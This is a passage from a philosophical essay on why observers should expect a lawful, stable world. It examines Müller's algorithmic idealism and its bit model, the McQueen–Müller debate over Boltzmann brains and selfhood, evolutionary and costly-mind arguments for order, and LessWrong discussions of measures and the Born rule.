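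A more serious difficulty is that a single subject could no longer learn from its observations. If every guest who wakes is me, I wake up whichever policy the organisers followed, so waking is not evidence for either. Zuboff accepts this, but recommends acting as if everyone woke, because I will then be right in more of my experiences. The same problem arises for any experiment. In Bostrom's example of the radiation left over from the big bang, someone gets a reading of 2.7 degrees whichever theory is true, and on Zuboff's view that person is always me. To tell the theories apart, Zuboff would have to compare how much of my experience contains each reading, which again requires a measure.

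The self-sampling assumption only tells people who exist to reason as if they were randomly drawn from all observers. It doesn't imply that they would have existed whatever happened, just as a researcher can treat each person in a survey of lottery winners as a random winner without implying that they would have won whatever numbers came up. Reading the assumption as a claim about what a self is can also lead to the view that there is only one subject. On that reading, you might have been someone else if your parents had never met. If only one observer had ever lived, you would have been that observer, and so would everyone else, so perhaps all observers share one underlying self.

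On a more limited version of this idea, exact duplicates are one person until their experiences diverge, so that person no longer has to ask which duplicate they are. But if some duplicates are about to see the teacup stay on the table and others to see it turn into a pheasant, the person still needs to know which to expect.

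## Deriving the world from the observer's own state

In most theories, we work out what a person should expect by describing a world, finding the person in it, and calculating how that world develops. The physicist Markus Müller's theory, algorithmic idealism, starts with the observer instead. In it, a law of nature acts directly on the observer's own state, and the observer's experience then behaves as if there were a world around them.

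Müller's view changes the problem of lawless continuations. A minute before noon, a person is in the same state whether the laws around them are about to hold or to fail, so on his view there is no fact about which of the two worlds they are in. The only question is what they will see next, and his law gives the probability of each possibility.

### Questions that physics leaves open

*Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2025) begins with a dying patient in 2048 who has paid a company to scan their brain and run it in a simulated world. The patient asks whether they will really wake up there. The doctor, a former physicist, replies that this is not a question. The doctor says that a human being exists now, a computer will run a simulation later, and there is nothing else to know.

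No experiment could show anyone else whether the patient's own experience continues in the simulation, because the simulated person will remember the deathbed and report having woken from it either way. Müller still thinks the patient's question has an answer, because anyone who goes through with the procedure will find out what happens to them.

Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, use the name Restriction A for a gap in physical theories, which do not always provide joint predictions for what all the observers in a situation will see. Sometimes they provide no prediction even for a single observer. Suppose a machine makes infinitely many copies of you, each slightly less like you than the one before. You cannot be equally likely to find yourself as each copy, and physics offers no other rule for assigning the probabilities.

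Restriction A can also affect several observers at once. In some quantum thought experiments, one observer measures a sealed laboratory that contains another. Under certain assumptions, chiefly that a choice made in one place cannot affect distant results, no single set of probabilities covers what all the observers see. Müller wants to close this gap in the probabilities for single observers, but he accepts it for groups and takes it as a sign that observers do not always share a world.

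Müller's *Information-theoretic idealism* uses a thought experiment to explain how an observer's state could be enough to predict what comes next. Imagine removing the earth from the universe, freezing it at one instant and giving it to a team of infinitely clever scientists. The team could use its fossils, photographs of galaxies and physics textbooks to reconstruct a plausible rest of the universe and predict what the earth would do next. In this sense, the information in the earth implies a plausible universe around it. Müller thinks the same is true of smaller things, such as a brain.

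### The two postulates

Algorithmic idealism rests on two postulates:

- Self states: at any subjective moment, you are one of a countable collection of abstract patterns. Everything there is to say about your past and future depends on that pattern.
- State change: from your present self state x, you will pass to a different self state y. Which one is a matter of chance, and the chance of y is whatever a universal method of induction would predict from x.

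A person's self state includes their experiences and memories, conscious or not. It does not include the craters on the far side of the moon unless the person has seen a photograph of them. A patient under anaesthetic and a hard disk also have self states, because a self state need not be conscious.

Müller holds that you are "an unembedded pattern". Many philosophers would agree that a person is a pattern, but they would say that the pattern exists in a particular brain at a particular place. On his view, if several brains contain your pattern, there is no hidden fact about which one is you. McQueen and Müller compare this to the number five, which is the number of fingers on each hand and doesn't belong to one hand rather than the other.

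The chances in the second postulate are objective and do not depend on what anyone believes. *Law without law* gives the example of an insect crawling along the edge of a table, which has a large chance of soon being in a state of falling even if it cannot hold beliefs. Its nervous system may contain enough information to indicate the edge, and this is sufficient for the law to apply.

### The bit model

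Müller has worked out one mathematical version of these postulates, the bit model. A self state is a finite string of 0s and 1s, and at each step it grows by one bit. The chance that the next bit is b is

P(b | x) = P(xb) / P(x)

Here xb is the string x followed by b. P(x) is a form of algorithmic probability, the chance that a universal computer fed random bits produces output that begins with x. The computer may stop printing after x, so Müller rescales the chances of 0 and 1 to add up to 1. If P(x) is 0.02 and P(x1) is 0.015, the chance that the next bit is 1 is 0.75.

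The continuation with the shorter program is usually more likely. After a run of n ones, the chance of a zero is on the order of 1/n for most n, so a long run will probably continue. The computer only defines the probabilities, so nobody has to run it.

The bits have no meaning by themselves. A different coding of self states could swap every 0 and 1, and Müller proves that the predictions would stay the same, much as the predictions of general relativity do not depend on the choice of coordinates. Every universal computer gives its own probabilities, and the proof relies on Müller's unusual rule that only what all of them agree on counts as a prediction.

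*Law without law* defends this rule with a conversation between three physicists. The first believes in Newton's mechanics and complains that quantum theory gives only probabilities. The second defends quantum theory but complains that Müller's theory gives only a family of probability assignments. The third replies that nature may not contain enough structure to fix the probabilities either.

The model's main flaw is that observers never forget. Each self state contains all the earlier ones, because the string only gets longer. Müller made this simplification to use existing theorems about algorithmic probability, and he regards the model as preliminary.

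### How an external world appears

The first result applies to any single property that a program can check in a finite time, such as "at least 90 per cent of the bits so far are ones", provided that a state with the property can always keep it at the next step. Müller proves that if the property has held at every step so far, the chance of losing it at the next step tends to zero as the string grows. The sum of these chances over all steps is finite and tends to be smaller for simpler properties.

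This is weaker than it sounds, because of a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Compare the rule "the last bit is 1" with the rule "the last bit is 1 up to step N, and 0 after that". Before step N, every observation that fits one rule fits the other, and the theorem covers both, but they cannot both continue to hold. Müller answers that the theorem describes only the long run, and that the simpler rule becomes reliable sooner. The second rule is like the pheasant example, so the protection against it comes from the extra bits needed to specify N, just as extra bits gave protection when the weights were on whole worlds.

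A second theorem covers whole systems of laws. Let μ be the probabilities that some computable world assigns to an observer's successive bits, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that generates them. That program has to specify the observer's place in the world as well as its laws. Then, with probability at least 2^(−K(μ)),

P(b | x₁…xₙ) − μ(b | x₁…xₙ) → 0 as n → ∞

An observer's experience has some chance of coming to follow the laws of any given computable world μ. The proof uses Solomonoff's result that if μ produces the bits, a predictor who uses algorithmic probability will learn its laws with probability 1. Müller instead uses algorithmic probability as the law that sets the chances of what the observer experiences. Algorithmic probability gives any set of histories at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it, so the histories on which the predictor succeeds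 have a probability of at least 2^(−K(μ)) under Müller's law.

When this happens, the observer can predict its experience by imagining a larger process that contains it. Müller identifies this process with the external world. The process starts from a short program and grows more complicated as it runs, so an observer who works backwards will find simpler and simpler states, and finally a beginning, which Müller compares to the big bang. The laws can be simple even if the events are not. For example, quantum theory has a short rule for what happens when a physicist measures a particle's spin alternately along two perpendicular directions, but it predicts a sequence of results like the tosses of a fair coin, which has no short description.

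For any one world, however, the guaranteed probability is tiny. If our laws take 1,000 bits to describe and your place in the world takes another 400, it is 2^(−1,400), or about 10^(−421). But the theory can tolerate this if an observer's experience is likely enough to follow *some* computable world, just as a lottery can be certain to have a winner even though each ticket has a tiny chance. Müller does not know whether the probability of following some computable world is 1. He assumes from then on that the observer's experience does so, and suggests that a weaker kind of lawfulness might hold even if it doesn't.

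A computable world need not resemble ours. A fair coin counts as one, and is among the simplest. If its program takes 20 bits, the theorem guarantees a chance of about one in a million that the observer's bits will look like noise forever, which is far more than it guarantees for our laws. A world that follows our laws until noon and then breaks them is also computable. The guaranteed chances are only minimums, so they do not prove that simple worlds are more likely than complicated ones, although Müller expects that they are.

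Appealing to observer selection again can explain why a thinker's past has been orderly, because noise contains nobody who wonders about the laws. Müller says that very few self states describe anything like an observer. But observer selection doesn't explain the next bit, for which the theory relies on the second postulate.

### When two observers share a world

So far there has been only one observer. Suppose that Alice's experience has come to follow a computable world, and that in it she meets Bob. His brain contains a self state z, which grows as he learns things. Two sets of chances now apply to him:

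- The third-person chances come from the laws of Alice's world. They determine what she is likely to see happen to Bob.
- The first-person chances come from the second postulate, applied to z. They determine what someone in Bob's state is likely to experience.

In ordinary physics, the probability that Alice will see Bob experience something matches the probability that Bob will experience it. If Alice is almost certain to see Bob watch the sun rise tomorrow, then Bob is almost certain to see it rise. In Müller's theory this match needs proof, because Bob's experience depends on his own state and not on Alice's world.

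Müller proves that the two sets of chances grow closer as Bob's string gets longer. The third-person chances are computable because Alice's world and the rule that picks out Bob's state in it are both computable. Solomonoff's result then implies that algorithmic probability converges to them. The proof assumes that Bob survives forever, never forgets anything and never stops learning. The convergence has probability 1 under the laws of Alice's world, so the theorem is stated from her point of view.

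Bob's state must also be complex enough that, roughly, its description is much longer than that of the third-person chances, which includes Alice's laws and Bob's place in her world. Suppose the third-person chances take 1,400 bits to describe and Bob's state takes only 100. A program slightly longer than 100 bits can print Bob's state and then continue in some other way. This program outweighs the 1,400-bit program for Alice's world, so Bob's own chances will generally differ from those Alice sees. *Law without law* supports this condition with an informal argument but does not fully prove it.

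When the two sets of chances differ, Müller calls the Bob whom Alice sees a probabilistic zombie. This Bob may be fully conscious and remember being Bob, but he is a very unlikely continuation of the Bob she knew. The word "zombie" wrongly suggests a body with no mind, and Müller later changed the name to "changeling", after the children that fairies were said to leave in place of stolen ones.

Müller illustrates this with a computer that simulates a simple world with intelligent inhabitants. You watch one of them, Charlie, whose state is complex enough for the two sets of chances to agree. Then you put a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to her house, and on your screen Charlie is astonished. But her first-person chances depend only on her state before the rabbit appeared, and induction from that state does not predict a rabbit. Someone in that state will therefore probably go on to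 experience the undisturbed world, not the astonishment you see on your screen.

Switching off a simulation that receives nothing from outside does not end its inhabitants' experience, because their states still have the same likely successors. If people outside interfere regularly, the best explanation of an inhabitant's state will eventually include those people, and their actions will then affect what the inhabitant can expect.

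If a meteorite has a 99 per cent chance of killing Bob, Alice will probably see him die. But the second postulate always gives Bob a next state, so from his own point of view he cannot stop existing. The bit model cannot describe what he would experience, because the impact would presumably destroy much of his memory.

The theory is less solipsistic than its starting point suggests. All self states exist as mathematical objects, and Alice can usually treat the people she meets as having the experiences they appear to have. But the theory gives no definite number of observers, because it contains states and transitions, and "observer" is a loose word for a series of states.

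### Boltzmann brains

Suppose a vast universe contains one Bob on a planet and 10^90 Boltzmann brains in exactly the same state, x. The Bob on the planet will go on to see ordinary things, while the brains will see chaos if they last long enough to see anything. If Bob works out his chances by counting the brains, he should expect chaos at odds of 10^90 to 1.

In Müller's theory, Bob is the state x that the man on the planet and the brains all contain, so he cannot meaningfully ask which of them he is. To predict what he will experience next, he compares P(ordinary bits | x) with P(chaotic bits | x), neither of which depends on the number of brains.

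To show that the ordinary bits win, Müller compares programs that generate the universe and then follow one copy of Bob's state through it. A program contributes more if it is short and if it makes x likely. Suppose that x is 10^10 bits long, and that our laws and Bob's place on the planet take 1,400 bits. Suppose also that the chance events in his life take 10^9 bits to record. The three kinds of program then compare as follows:

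| What the program follows | Length of program | Bits for x to arise by chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob on the planet | 1,400 | 10^9 | 10^9 + 1,400 |
| Brains found by a random scan | about 1,400 | about 10^10 | about 10^10 |
| A brain chosen because it is in state x | at least 10^9 + 1,433 | 0 | at least 10^9 + 1,433 |

The random scan is short, but it would produce Bob's exact memories only by an absurd coincidence. The last program searches for x instead, so it must contain a full description of x. Müller concludes that the brains are zombies in both cases, and that their existence has "no relevance whatsoever" to what anyone will experience.

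The figures in the table suggest a more modest conclusion. The shortest description of x consists of the laws that produced Bob on the planet and the record of chance events in his life. The last program has to contain all of this, plus 33 bits to mark where x ends and a few more for the search instructions, so its total is only slightly larger than the total for Bob on the planet. The difference makes chaos less likely by a factor of about ten billion, though the exact factor depends on the choice of computer. The risk is about the same as that of any other sudden break in Bob's experience. Müller is still right that the number of brains makes no difference, because naming one brain out of 10^90 takes about 299 bits, which cancels the advantage of having so many.

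Carroll and others reject cosmological theories that produce too many Boltzmann brains. If Müller's account is correct, an observer should expect ordinary experience under any of these theories, so having it is no evidence against them. Müller told the science writer George Musser that cosmologists "cannot rule out cosmological models" because the models contain such brains (Musser 2022, *The Quantum Identity Crisis*).

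### What are the chances chances of?

In July 2026, Müller published a debate about the theory with the philosopher Kelvin McQueen, who believes that a physical world is fundamental. They followed a five-step procedure from their paper *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (McQueen and Müller, 2026), designed for disputes that experiments cannot easily settle. The opponents agree on what would count as progress and publish only if they achieve it. In this debate, progress meant that either McQueen conceded that the theory could answer an objection with new and non-obvious arguments, or Müller conceded that the theory needed new concepts or revisions.

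McQueen first objects that the second postulate is not well defined. It gives the chance that "you" will pass from x to y, but the theory contains only patterns, which do not move. McQueen considers two ways to fix this, which correspond to two theories of the self that the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished.

On the Ego Theory, a self is a basic thing, like a soul, that exists in addition to its experiences. The chances would then describe a self that jumps at random from one pattern to another. McQueen points out that there would then be a definite number of selves, but Müller's treatment of Boltzmann brains relies on there being no such number. The jumps would also leave some patterns without a self. If a relative's self made an unlikely jump into a Boltzmann brain's experience while you were talking, you would notice nothing unusual, even though that self was gone.

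Parfit's example of a divided brain makes the difficulty clearer. Surgeons separate the two halves of a patient's brain and put each in a new body, and both survive. The theory gives the patient a chance of about 1/2 of becoming each of the two resulting people. If a single self makes the jump, one of the two people has no self, and nobody can tell which. Every self could even jump into the same pattern at once, leaving all the others without one, though this is very improbable.

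On the Bundle Theory, which Parfit favoured, a self is only a series of mental states with enough continuity between them. If a machine destroyed your body and built an exact copy on a space station, a bundle theorist could say there is no deep fact about whether you survived. This view would suit a theory without basic selves. But McQueen argues that the continuity comes from the physical world, in which one brain state leads to the next, and Müller's patterns have no positions in space or time.

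The contents of the patterns cannot provide the continuity either. In one pattern that could follow your present state, you read the next sentence. In another you reread the first one, and in a third you throw the paper away. All of these patterns exist, and each has some chance of coming next. Defining a self as the series of most likely transitions would mean that nothing unlikely could ever happen to anyone, and the patient with the divided brain would have no single most likely successor.

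Müller replies that the theory does not need selves. Physicists use the probabilities in quantum theory successfully without ever having agreed on what those probabilities mean. Similarly, P(y | x) expresses what you should expect if you knew your complete state, and Müller takes the question "what will happen to me next?" as basic, without defining "me".

Müller then describes a machine that copies Alice, shows the two copies different things, copies each of them again, and repeats this n times. All 2^n people at the end are conscious and remember being Alice, so, contrary to the Ego Theory, none of them is an empty body. Before the copying starts, Alice still has a definite chance of ending up in each of the final states, which a bundle theorist cannot assign her. No record in the world shows which result "really" happened, because the chances concern only her private future. Some of the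 final people will have had such improbable experiences that they reject the theory, but Müller says that you are very unlikely to become one of them.

This last remark shows that the objection still has force. All the final people exist and all of them were Alice, so something has to give meaning to the claim that she is unlikely to become one of the unlucky ones. Müller says that nothing jumps and that the weights are more than a number attached to each person. The comparison with quantum theory helps less than he needs, because physicists can repeat a quantum experiment many times and compare the results with the predicted frequencies. Müller accepts this difference, and both authors list the question of what P(y | x) means as a valid objection that needs more work.

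### Traces of chaos in a Boltzmann brain

McQueen's second objection is to the claim that a Boltzmann brain and an ordinary brain can share the state x. They easily could if x contained only conscious experience, but Müller also includes unconscious information, such as the signs of the table's edge in the insect's state. A Boltzmann brain's outer layers touch hot, chaotic surroundings, so its state may already carry traces of them. Induction would then predict that the brain is about to disintegrate, and P(chaotic bits | x) would be high. Müller could exclude such traces from the definition of x, but McQueen thinks that would be an arbitrary choice made only to get the desired result. States with these traces exist however x is defined, and yours may be one of them.

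Müller's answer starts from thermodynamics. If A is the brain and B its surroundings, the information that each contains about the other is

I(A:B) = S(A) + S(B) − S(AB)

where S is entropy. Nearly all fluctuations that produce a given state x have about as much entropy as they can while still producing it. This makes S(AB) equal to S(A) + S(B), so the information is about zero. The brain therefore contains almost no clue to its surroundings. Whatever it sees next will have no pattern in common with x, and the shortest way to describe the new bits will be to list them one by one, which makes any particular chaotic experience very improbable. An ordinary brain has spent years interacting with its surroundings, so its state helps to predict them.

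Müller divides the observer's state x into a conscious part c and an unconscious part u. He agrees that if u did contain substantial traces of the chaos, McQueen would be right about that state. In what Müller calls a deceiving state, someone who knew only c would draw very different conclusions from someone who knew all of x, as with a brain in a vat that is about to learn the truth. He does not claim that such states are impossible or even unlikely. In a surprising state, c is usually a good guide, but something in u occasionally has unexpected consequences, as when the insect falls.

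The reply works for a fixed state x. If all of x looks like the state of a person on a planet, adding more brains in that state does not make chaos more likely. The reply is weaker for a person who knows only c and wonders which u goes with it. Müller says the vast majority of Boltzmann brains have no traces of their surroundings, but the number of brains is supposed to be irrelevant in his theory. The theory gives probabilities for the next state but no rule for guessing the present one.

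McQueen and Müller list this as the second valid objection: a theory of chances needs an account of what people should believe when they cannot know their whole state. They say that neither objection requires changes to the postulates, but both call for further clarification. They consider the collaboration a success, partly because it exposed a difference between their fields. Müller, as a physicist, wanted predictions, and McQueen wanted to know what the terms in them meant. Müller writes that he now understands his theory much better. They do not report that McQueen changed his position, and they leave readers to judge the replies.

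The exchange also clarified that an observer's life can be surprising even though the theory favours whatever induction would expect. A simple rule can produce very surprising behaviour, as some cellular automata do, and an observer who knows only part of its own state will often fail to predict what happens next. Critics had commonly thought that the theory predicts a boring life.

### Does the law explain stability or assume it?

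Musser distinguishes a weak and a strong reading of Müller's approach. On the weak reading, there is a real world outside us, and Solomonoff's method is the most rational way to reason about it. This does not explain why the world is stable, because its laws could still fail, and even the best reasoner's predictions would then be wrong. Müller prefers the strong reading, on which the method itself determines what happens, so a law of nature makes induction work.

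The second postulate assumes stability in its most general form by making futures that continue the patterns of the past more likely, which is why the teacup stays a teacup. The theorems show that regularities can also fit together into a single world with simple laws and a simple beginning, which other people can share. This does not obviously follow from the postulate alone. So the theory assumes some kind of stability and explains why it might take the form of a physical world.

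Every theory has to assume something, and a physicist who writes down the laws of nature also assumes that they will continue to hold. Müller considers his own assumption weaker than the physicist's because science already depends on induction. This is a fair point against ordinary physics, but it is less effective against someone who believes that all mathematical structures exist and wants to know why induction works.

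For that person, Müller's more relevant argument is that algorithmic probability comes from mathematics itself. He compares mathematics to an urn that contains every finite string. Drawing a string means describing it, so strings with short descriptions come up more often. But one could also generate strings by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Every continuation would then be equally likely, and no regularity would last. Both methods are equally mathematical, so preferring descriptions to coin tosses is a further choice.

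Müller also argues that Solomonoff's method agrees with physics wherever anyone can test it, so it is reasonable to extend it to copying, simulation and Boltzmann brains. This argument also relies on induction, so it cannot show why induction should be trusted, though it may persuade someone who already trusts it.

The choice of computer limits what the theory can predict, even on the strong reading. *Law without law* grants that a suitable choice of computer can give the next bit almost any probability between 0 and 1. Since Müller accepts only the predictions on which all computers agree, the theory strictly makes no prediction about whether the teacup will still be there in a second. It predicts that a regularity will become reliable if it lasts long enough, but not how long that takes. Müller replies that people must choose one computer and keep to it, and that all scientists start from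 some prior and correct it as they learn. This helps in the long run, but it doesn't resolve the worry about whether the teacup will be there in the next second.

In the assessment *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024, revised August 2026), Sienicki stresses that the strongest theorems apply only to the bit model. Müller is looking for a version in which observers can forget. In one possibility he sketches, you wander among the self states, visiting each one infinitely often. You seem to live in one world until some event destroys most of your memory, and later you seem to live in another. Nobody has shown that the theorems still hold in such a model, or that any version reproduces the statistics of quantum experiments. Sienicki leaves open whether the theory solves the puzzles about self-location or only replaces the usual assumptions with a new basic law.

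Müller's law gives a person at one moment probabilities for their next moment, which UDASSA could not do because it weights moments separately. But the law does not explain why an observer is a single being, because its first postulate already assumes one pattern at one moment. The theory also does not favour patterns of human size, since the whole earth has a self state, and so does the left half of a mammal's brain.

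## Explaining order and selfhood by their usefulness to evolved creatures

Müller makes induction reliable by adding a law of nature. An idea that makes fewer assumptions is that observers experience a stable world from one place because evolution has made them expect order and think of themselves as single beings. This explanation doesn't require adding a law, choosing a universal computer or weighting structures by simplicity.

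### The argument for order

The argument has four steps:

1. In an ordered world, an animal that expects familiar patterns to continue leaves more descendants than one that doesn't. It goes back to the tree that had fruit last week and stays away from the pool that had a crocodile.
2. Its young inherit the habit, so after many generations nearly every creature has it.
3. Creatures with this habit perceive lasting objects that behave in regular ways.
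4. Observers are evolved creatures, so they perceive a stable world.

Biologists already accept the first two steps, which explain why people's untaught expectations about falling stones and solid ground are mostly right, although nobody designed the match. Plants have no expectations, but their roots and leaves also suit the conditions they are likely to meet.

The third step is mistaken because expecting something is different from perceiving it. If a surgeon altered your brain so that you confidently expected to win the lottery every day, you would still lose almost every day and be disappointed. Likewise, if a teacup turned into a pheasant, a creature that had evolved to expect a teacup would still see the pheasant, and be astonished. Evolved perception may smooth over small disturbances, as Standish argues, but not one that large. The first two steps therefore explain why we *expect*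 a stable world, but not why the world is stable, which step 1 assumes with the words "in an ordered world".

### The argument for a single self

A rabbit's brain controls one body. When a hawk dives, the brain has to work out whether the hawk is heading for that body or for another rabbit, and move that body's legs. It also has to act at the right moment, because it can only move muscles in the present. A rabbit does better if its brain keeps track of where its body is, what is happening to it now, and which changes in its sensations come from its own movements. Creatures that evolved this way and can think about themselves will therefore think of themselves as one being, here and now.

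This argument explains singularity better than the previous one explains stability, because the feeling of being a single self is a way of representing things. It also suggests that the feeling is poor evidence about how many of you there are. On the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, a rabbit's brain is constantly branching, but signals don't pass between the branches, so the rabbit would gain nothing by keeping track of its other versions. Even if Zuboff is right that all experience belongs to one subject, each nervous system would have evolved to treat itself as separate.

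But modelling oneself as one body is useful only because nerves connect a body's parts to each other and not to other bodies, and because those parts survive or die together. These are stable physical facts, so the argument for selfhood relies on the order that the first argument was meant to explain. It also doesn't explain why this rabbit-sized pattern has experiences, or why one of the many creatures that think of themselves as "me" is me.

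### Where the argument becomes circular

To say that an animal "does well" by expecting order is to say that it leaves more descendants on average, and an average over possible futures requires weights. Suppose that one squirrel stores its nuts for the winter and another eats them at once. If the stored nuts are still there in winter, the first squirrel raises four young. If the nuts have vanished or turned into pebbles, it raises none. The second squirrel raises one in either case. Let μ be the total weight of the futures in which the nuts are still there. Then

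average young of the squirrel that stores = 4 × μ + 0 × (1 − μ) = 4μ

Storing nuts does better than eating them only if μ, the weight given to lawful futures, is greater than 1/4. If every mathematical structure exists, lawful and lawless futures are both real, so we can say that storing nuts is better only by assuming that μ is above this threshold. Counting descendants instead of weighting them doesn't avoid the assumption, because there are infinitely many in both kinds of future.

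A defender can correctly reply that natural selection doesn't average over futures. In our own past, squirrels that stored nuts left more young, and their genes spread. But a squirrel's genes reflect only past winters. A minute before noon, the squirrels in a world that becomes lawless at noon have the same genes and habits as those in a world that stays lawful.

Natural selection also needs order before it can start. Offspring have to resemble their parents, so cells must copy their DNA accurately for billions of years. This requirement is a lesser problem for the argument, because observer selection already accounts for an orderly past. The serious problem is that evolution can't explain why order continues into the future unless something already gives more weight to futures that resemble the past.

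### Costly minds

A stronger version of the argument starts with many worlds, some ordered and some not, instead of assuming an ordered one. We can then ask where minds like ours would evolve. Linch uses this approach in *Why Reality has a Well-Known Math Bias* to explain why mathematics describes nature so well, a fact that the physicist Eugene Wigner called unreasonable in 1960.

The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the energy in our food. Such an expensive organ can evolve only if each small improvement brings a benefit along the way. Linch's examples run from bacteria that follow chemicals towards food, through birds that migrate when the length of the day changes, to crows that drop nuts on roads for cars to crack and then wait for the traffic lights. Each ability builds on simpler ones, so a world that produces clever animals must have patterns at many levels. A shrimp at the bottom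 of a turbulent waterfall would gain nothing from a bigger brain, since any pattern it noticed would be gone a moment later. If a whole world were like that, its creatures would never get beyond simple reactions. Beings who can wonder about mathematics should therefore mostly find themselves in worlds with patterns that they can discover from the inside. (A world with a short program doesn't qualify if its inhabitants can't discover the pattern.)

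Linch says that this isn't circular, and the central comparison indeed isn't. It goes further than Tegmark's conditions for observers, because it concerns how often clever observers evolve and not only whether they can exist. But where most of them live also depends on how common each kind of world is:

(thinkers in simple worlds / thinkers in complicated worlds) = (weight of simple worlds / weight of complicated worlds) × (thinkers per simple world / thinkers per complicated world)

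Linch raises this problem too. If a simple world is 10^20 times better at producing mathematical minds, but there are 10^30 complicated worlds for every simple one, then minds in complicated worlds still outnumber those in simple worlds by 10 billion to one. The argument from the resources that minds require concerns only how well each kind of world produces minds. At Level IV, both kinds of world are infinitely numerous, so the ratio of complicated worlds to simple ones is undefined until someone chooses a measure.

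The argument also accounts for only some of the order we see. One reader of the essay imagined a universe with no exact laws, where engineers gradually collect techniques that usually work, some like mathematics and others like poetry or worship. Brains would be useful enough to evolve there too. Our ancestors needed to predict seasons and predators, but nothing in their lives depended on whether simple equations describe electrons and distant galaxies. Linch wonders whether we should expect physics to be less simple at very large and very small scales, but the laws physicists have found there are strikingly compact.

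The LessWrong reply *the reasonable effectiveness of mathematics* proposes instead that people make fewer mistakes when they reason in mathematics than in other languages. That may be why scientists prefer mathematics, but it doesn't explain why the world has laws for them to find.

There is one way to get from costly minds to a conclusion about the future. Suppose that the laws of each world fail at random, at some fixed rate r per year, and that any failure ends evolution there. The chance that a world lasts T years is then

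P(no failure in T years) = e^(−rT)

If a mind takes 4 billion years to evolve, a world that fails on average once every 100 million years has a chance of e^(−40), or about 4 × 10^(−18), of lasting long enough. A world that fails on average once every 100 billion years has a chance of about 96 per cent. Unless the second kind of world is vastly rarer than the first, nearly all minds evolve in worlds that rarely fail, and can expect their world's laws to last.

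But assuming a fixed rate of failure already links the future to the past. A mathematical structure that follows our laws until noon tomorrow and then breaks them has a single failure rather than a rate of failure. By then its inhabitants have evolved, and the benefits of their brains have long since outweighed the burdens. Treating such structures as if a random process with a constant rate had generated them means choosing a measure on them. Linch is about 70 per cent confident that the argument captures something real about evolution and mathematics. That seems reasonable for an explanation of why thinkers have an orderly past, but the argument gives no assurance that the order will continue tomorrow.

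### Is a measure part of what "our universe" means?

A supporter of the evolutionary account could answer that our universe already comes with a measure, so nobody has to add one. LessWrong users debated this in 2010 in the comments on Will Newsome's post *Taking Ideas Seriously*. Wei Dai, the inventor of UDASSA, had said there that he took Tegmark's multiverse seriously. A critic asked whether anyone had solved the problem of teacups turning into pheasants. Dai replied that he would bet a large sum against the pheasant, though he no longer thought of this as assigning it a low probability. The critic found this circular and asked why people would happen to prefer an ordered world.

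Another commenter, apparently Vladimir Nesov, answered that evolution took place in an ordered world and kept the creatures that worked there, so those creatures expect order. The critic replied that the bodies of rabbits and plants also suit some outcomes better than others, in line with our idea of probability. Rabbits aren't very clever and plants have no brains, so the explanation can't depend on what goes on in minds. The defender agreed that the common cause was evolution, which operates under our physics and a measure over outcomes. The critic objected that such a measure, which Dai had been trying to do without, would leave no problem to solve.

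The rest of the debate mostly concerned quantum mechanics. The critic asked whether our universe might also contain pointy-eared humanoids who ignore the Born rule, by which quantum probabilities are squared amplitudes. These creatures might quickly solve problems that would take our computers impossibly long. The equation for how a wave function changes contains no probabilities, so one could assign a different measure to the same wave function, and under that measure the creatures might flourish.

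The defender replied that they would not be in our universe in the usual sense, because "our universe" already means a world with its measure. Without a measure, physics wouldn't predict what anyone will see, and evolution wouldn't work. Similarly, the answer to "what is 2 + 2?" is 4 because the question assumes the ordinary rules of arithmetic. In the defender's view, asking why we aren't in a world with another measure is like asking why one is a human and not a dolphin. The critic still considered the argument circular unless someone could show that the Born rule was special, for example because other rules don't allow complicated machines to keep working.

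The defender may well be right about what "our universe" means, but we can ask the same question without the phrase. If the phrase refers only to a world in which lawful futures have most of the weight, then I don't know whether I am in our universe, and I still need to know whether to expect a pheasant.

The dolphin comparison doesn't remove this uncertainty. I can tell that I'm not a dolphin by looking at my hands, but a person at a minute to noon can't check whether their world will stay lawful. It is therefore sensible for them to ask what they should expect, even if it isn't sensible to ask "why am I not a dolphin?"

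### Computers that work under only one rule

Soon afterwards, the critic tried to find something special about the Born rule. *What a reduction of “probability” probably looks like*, the resulting post, credits both Dai and Nesov. The Born rule uses the exponent 2, but one can write down a similar rule for any exponent p:

P(branch i) = |aᵢ|^p / Σ |aⱼ|^p

Here aᵢ is the amplitude of branch i, and the sum runs over all branches. The post suggests that exponents other than 2 would give either too much or too little weight to events that lead to branching. Someone who sampled the wave function with the wrong exponent would see either endless explosions or something like a crystal near absolute zero. Perhaps only the exponent 2 gives a world calm enough for planets and active enough for evolution. The critic hadn't checked this guess mathematically. During the earlier debate, the critic had put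 the chance that the approach would fail at about 70 per cent, because worlds under other rules might look just as lawful.

The post's next example is a computer on a table. The computer keeps working in most of its near futures if one weights them by the Born rule, but perhaps not by another rule. Suppose, for example, that it works correctly in one branch with a squared amplitude of 0.99. The other 0.01 is spread evenly over a million branches in which it fails in different ways, so each of these has an amplitude of 0.0001.

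| Exponent | Weight of the working branch | Total weight of the failures | Chance that the computer works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 100 | about 1% |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.000001 | about 99.9999% |

All these figures can be calculated from the wave function without first deciding which row gives the real probabilities. One can therefore define "works reliably under the Born rule" without assuming that the rule is correct. An algorithm that runs on such a computer, and assumes it will keep running correctly, can conclude that futures with more Born weight are more likely. If a mind is an algorithm of this kind, it has a reason to expect what the Born rule predicts.

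That avoids part of the circle, but it still assumes that the algorithm keeps running, which is the stability that needed explaining. Also, a property that can be defined without weights doesn't determine which weights to use. In the example, the computer is even more reliable with an exponent of 3 than with 2, though other machines might not be, since correct operation can also involve branching. The critic imagined ships built to survive under the exponent 3. We would see such a ship destroy itself at launch, while its onboard computer would see everything around it behave wildly and itself become enormously powerful.

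A further drawback, acknowledged in the post, is that the proposal doesn't explain the results of experiments. Suppose a particle's spin has a 90 per cent chance of being up and a 10 per cent chance of being down. The computer can record either result and keep working equally well, so its reliability is no reason to expect "up". Its reliability also doesn't ensure that the teacup beside it stays a teacup, because the teacup could turn into a pheasant without disturbing any calculation.

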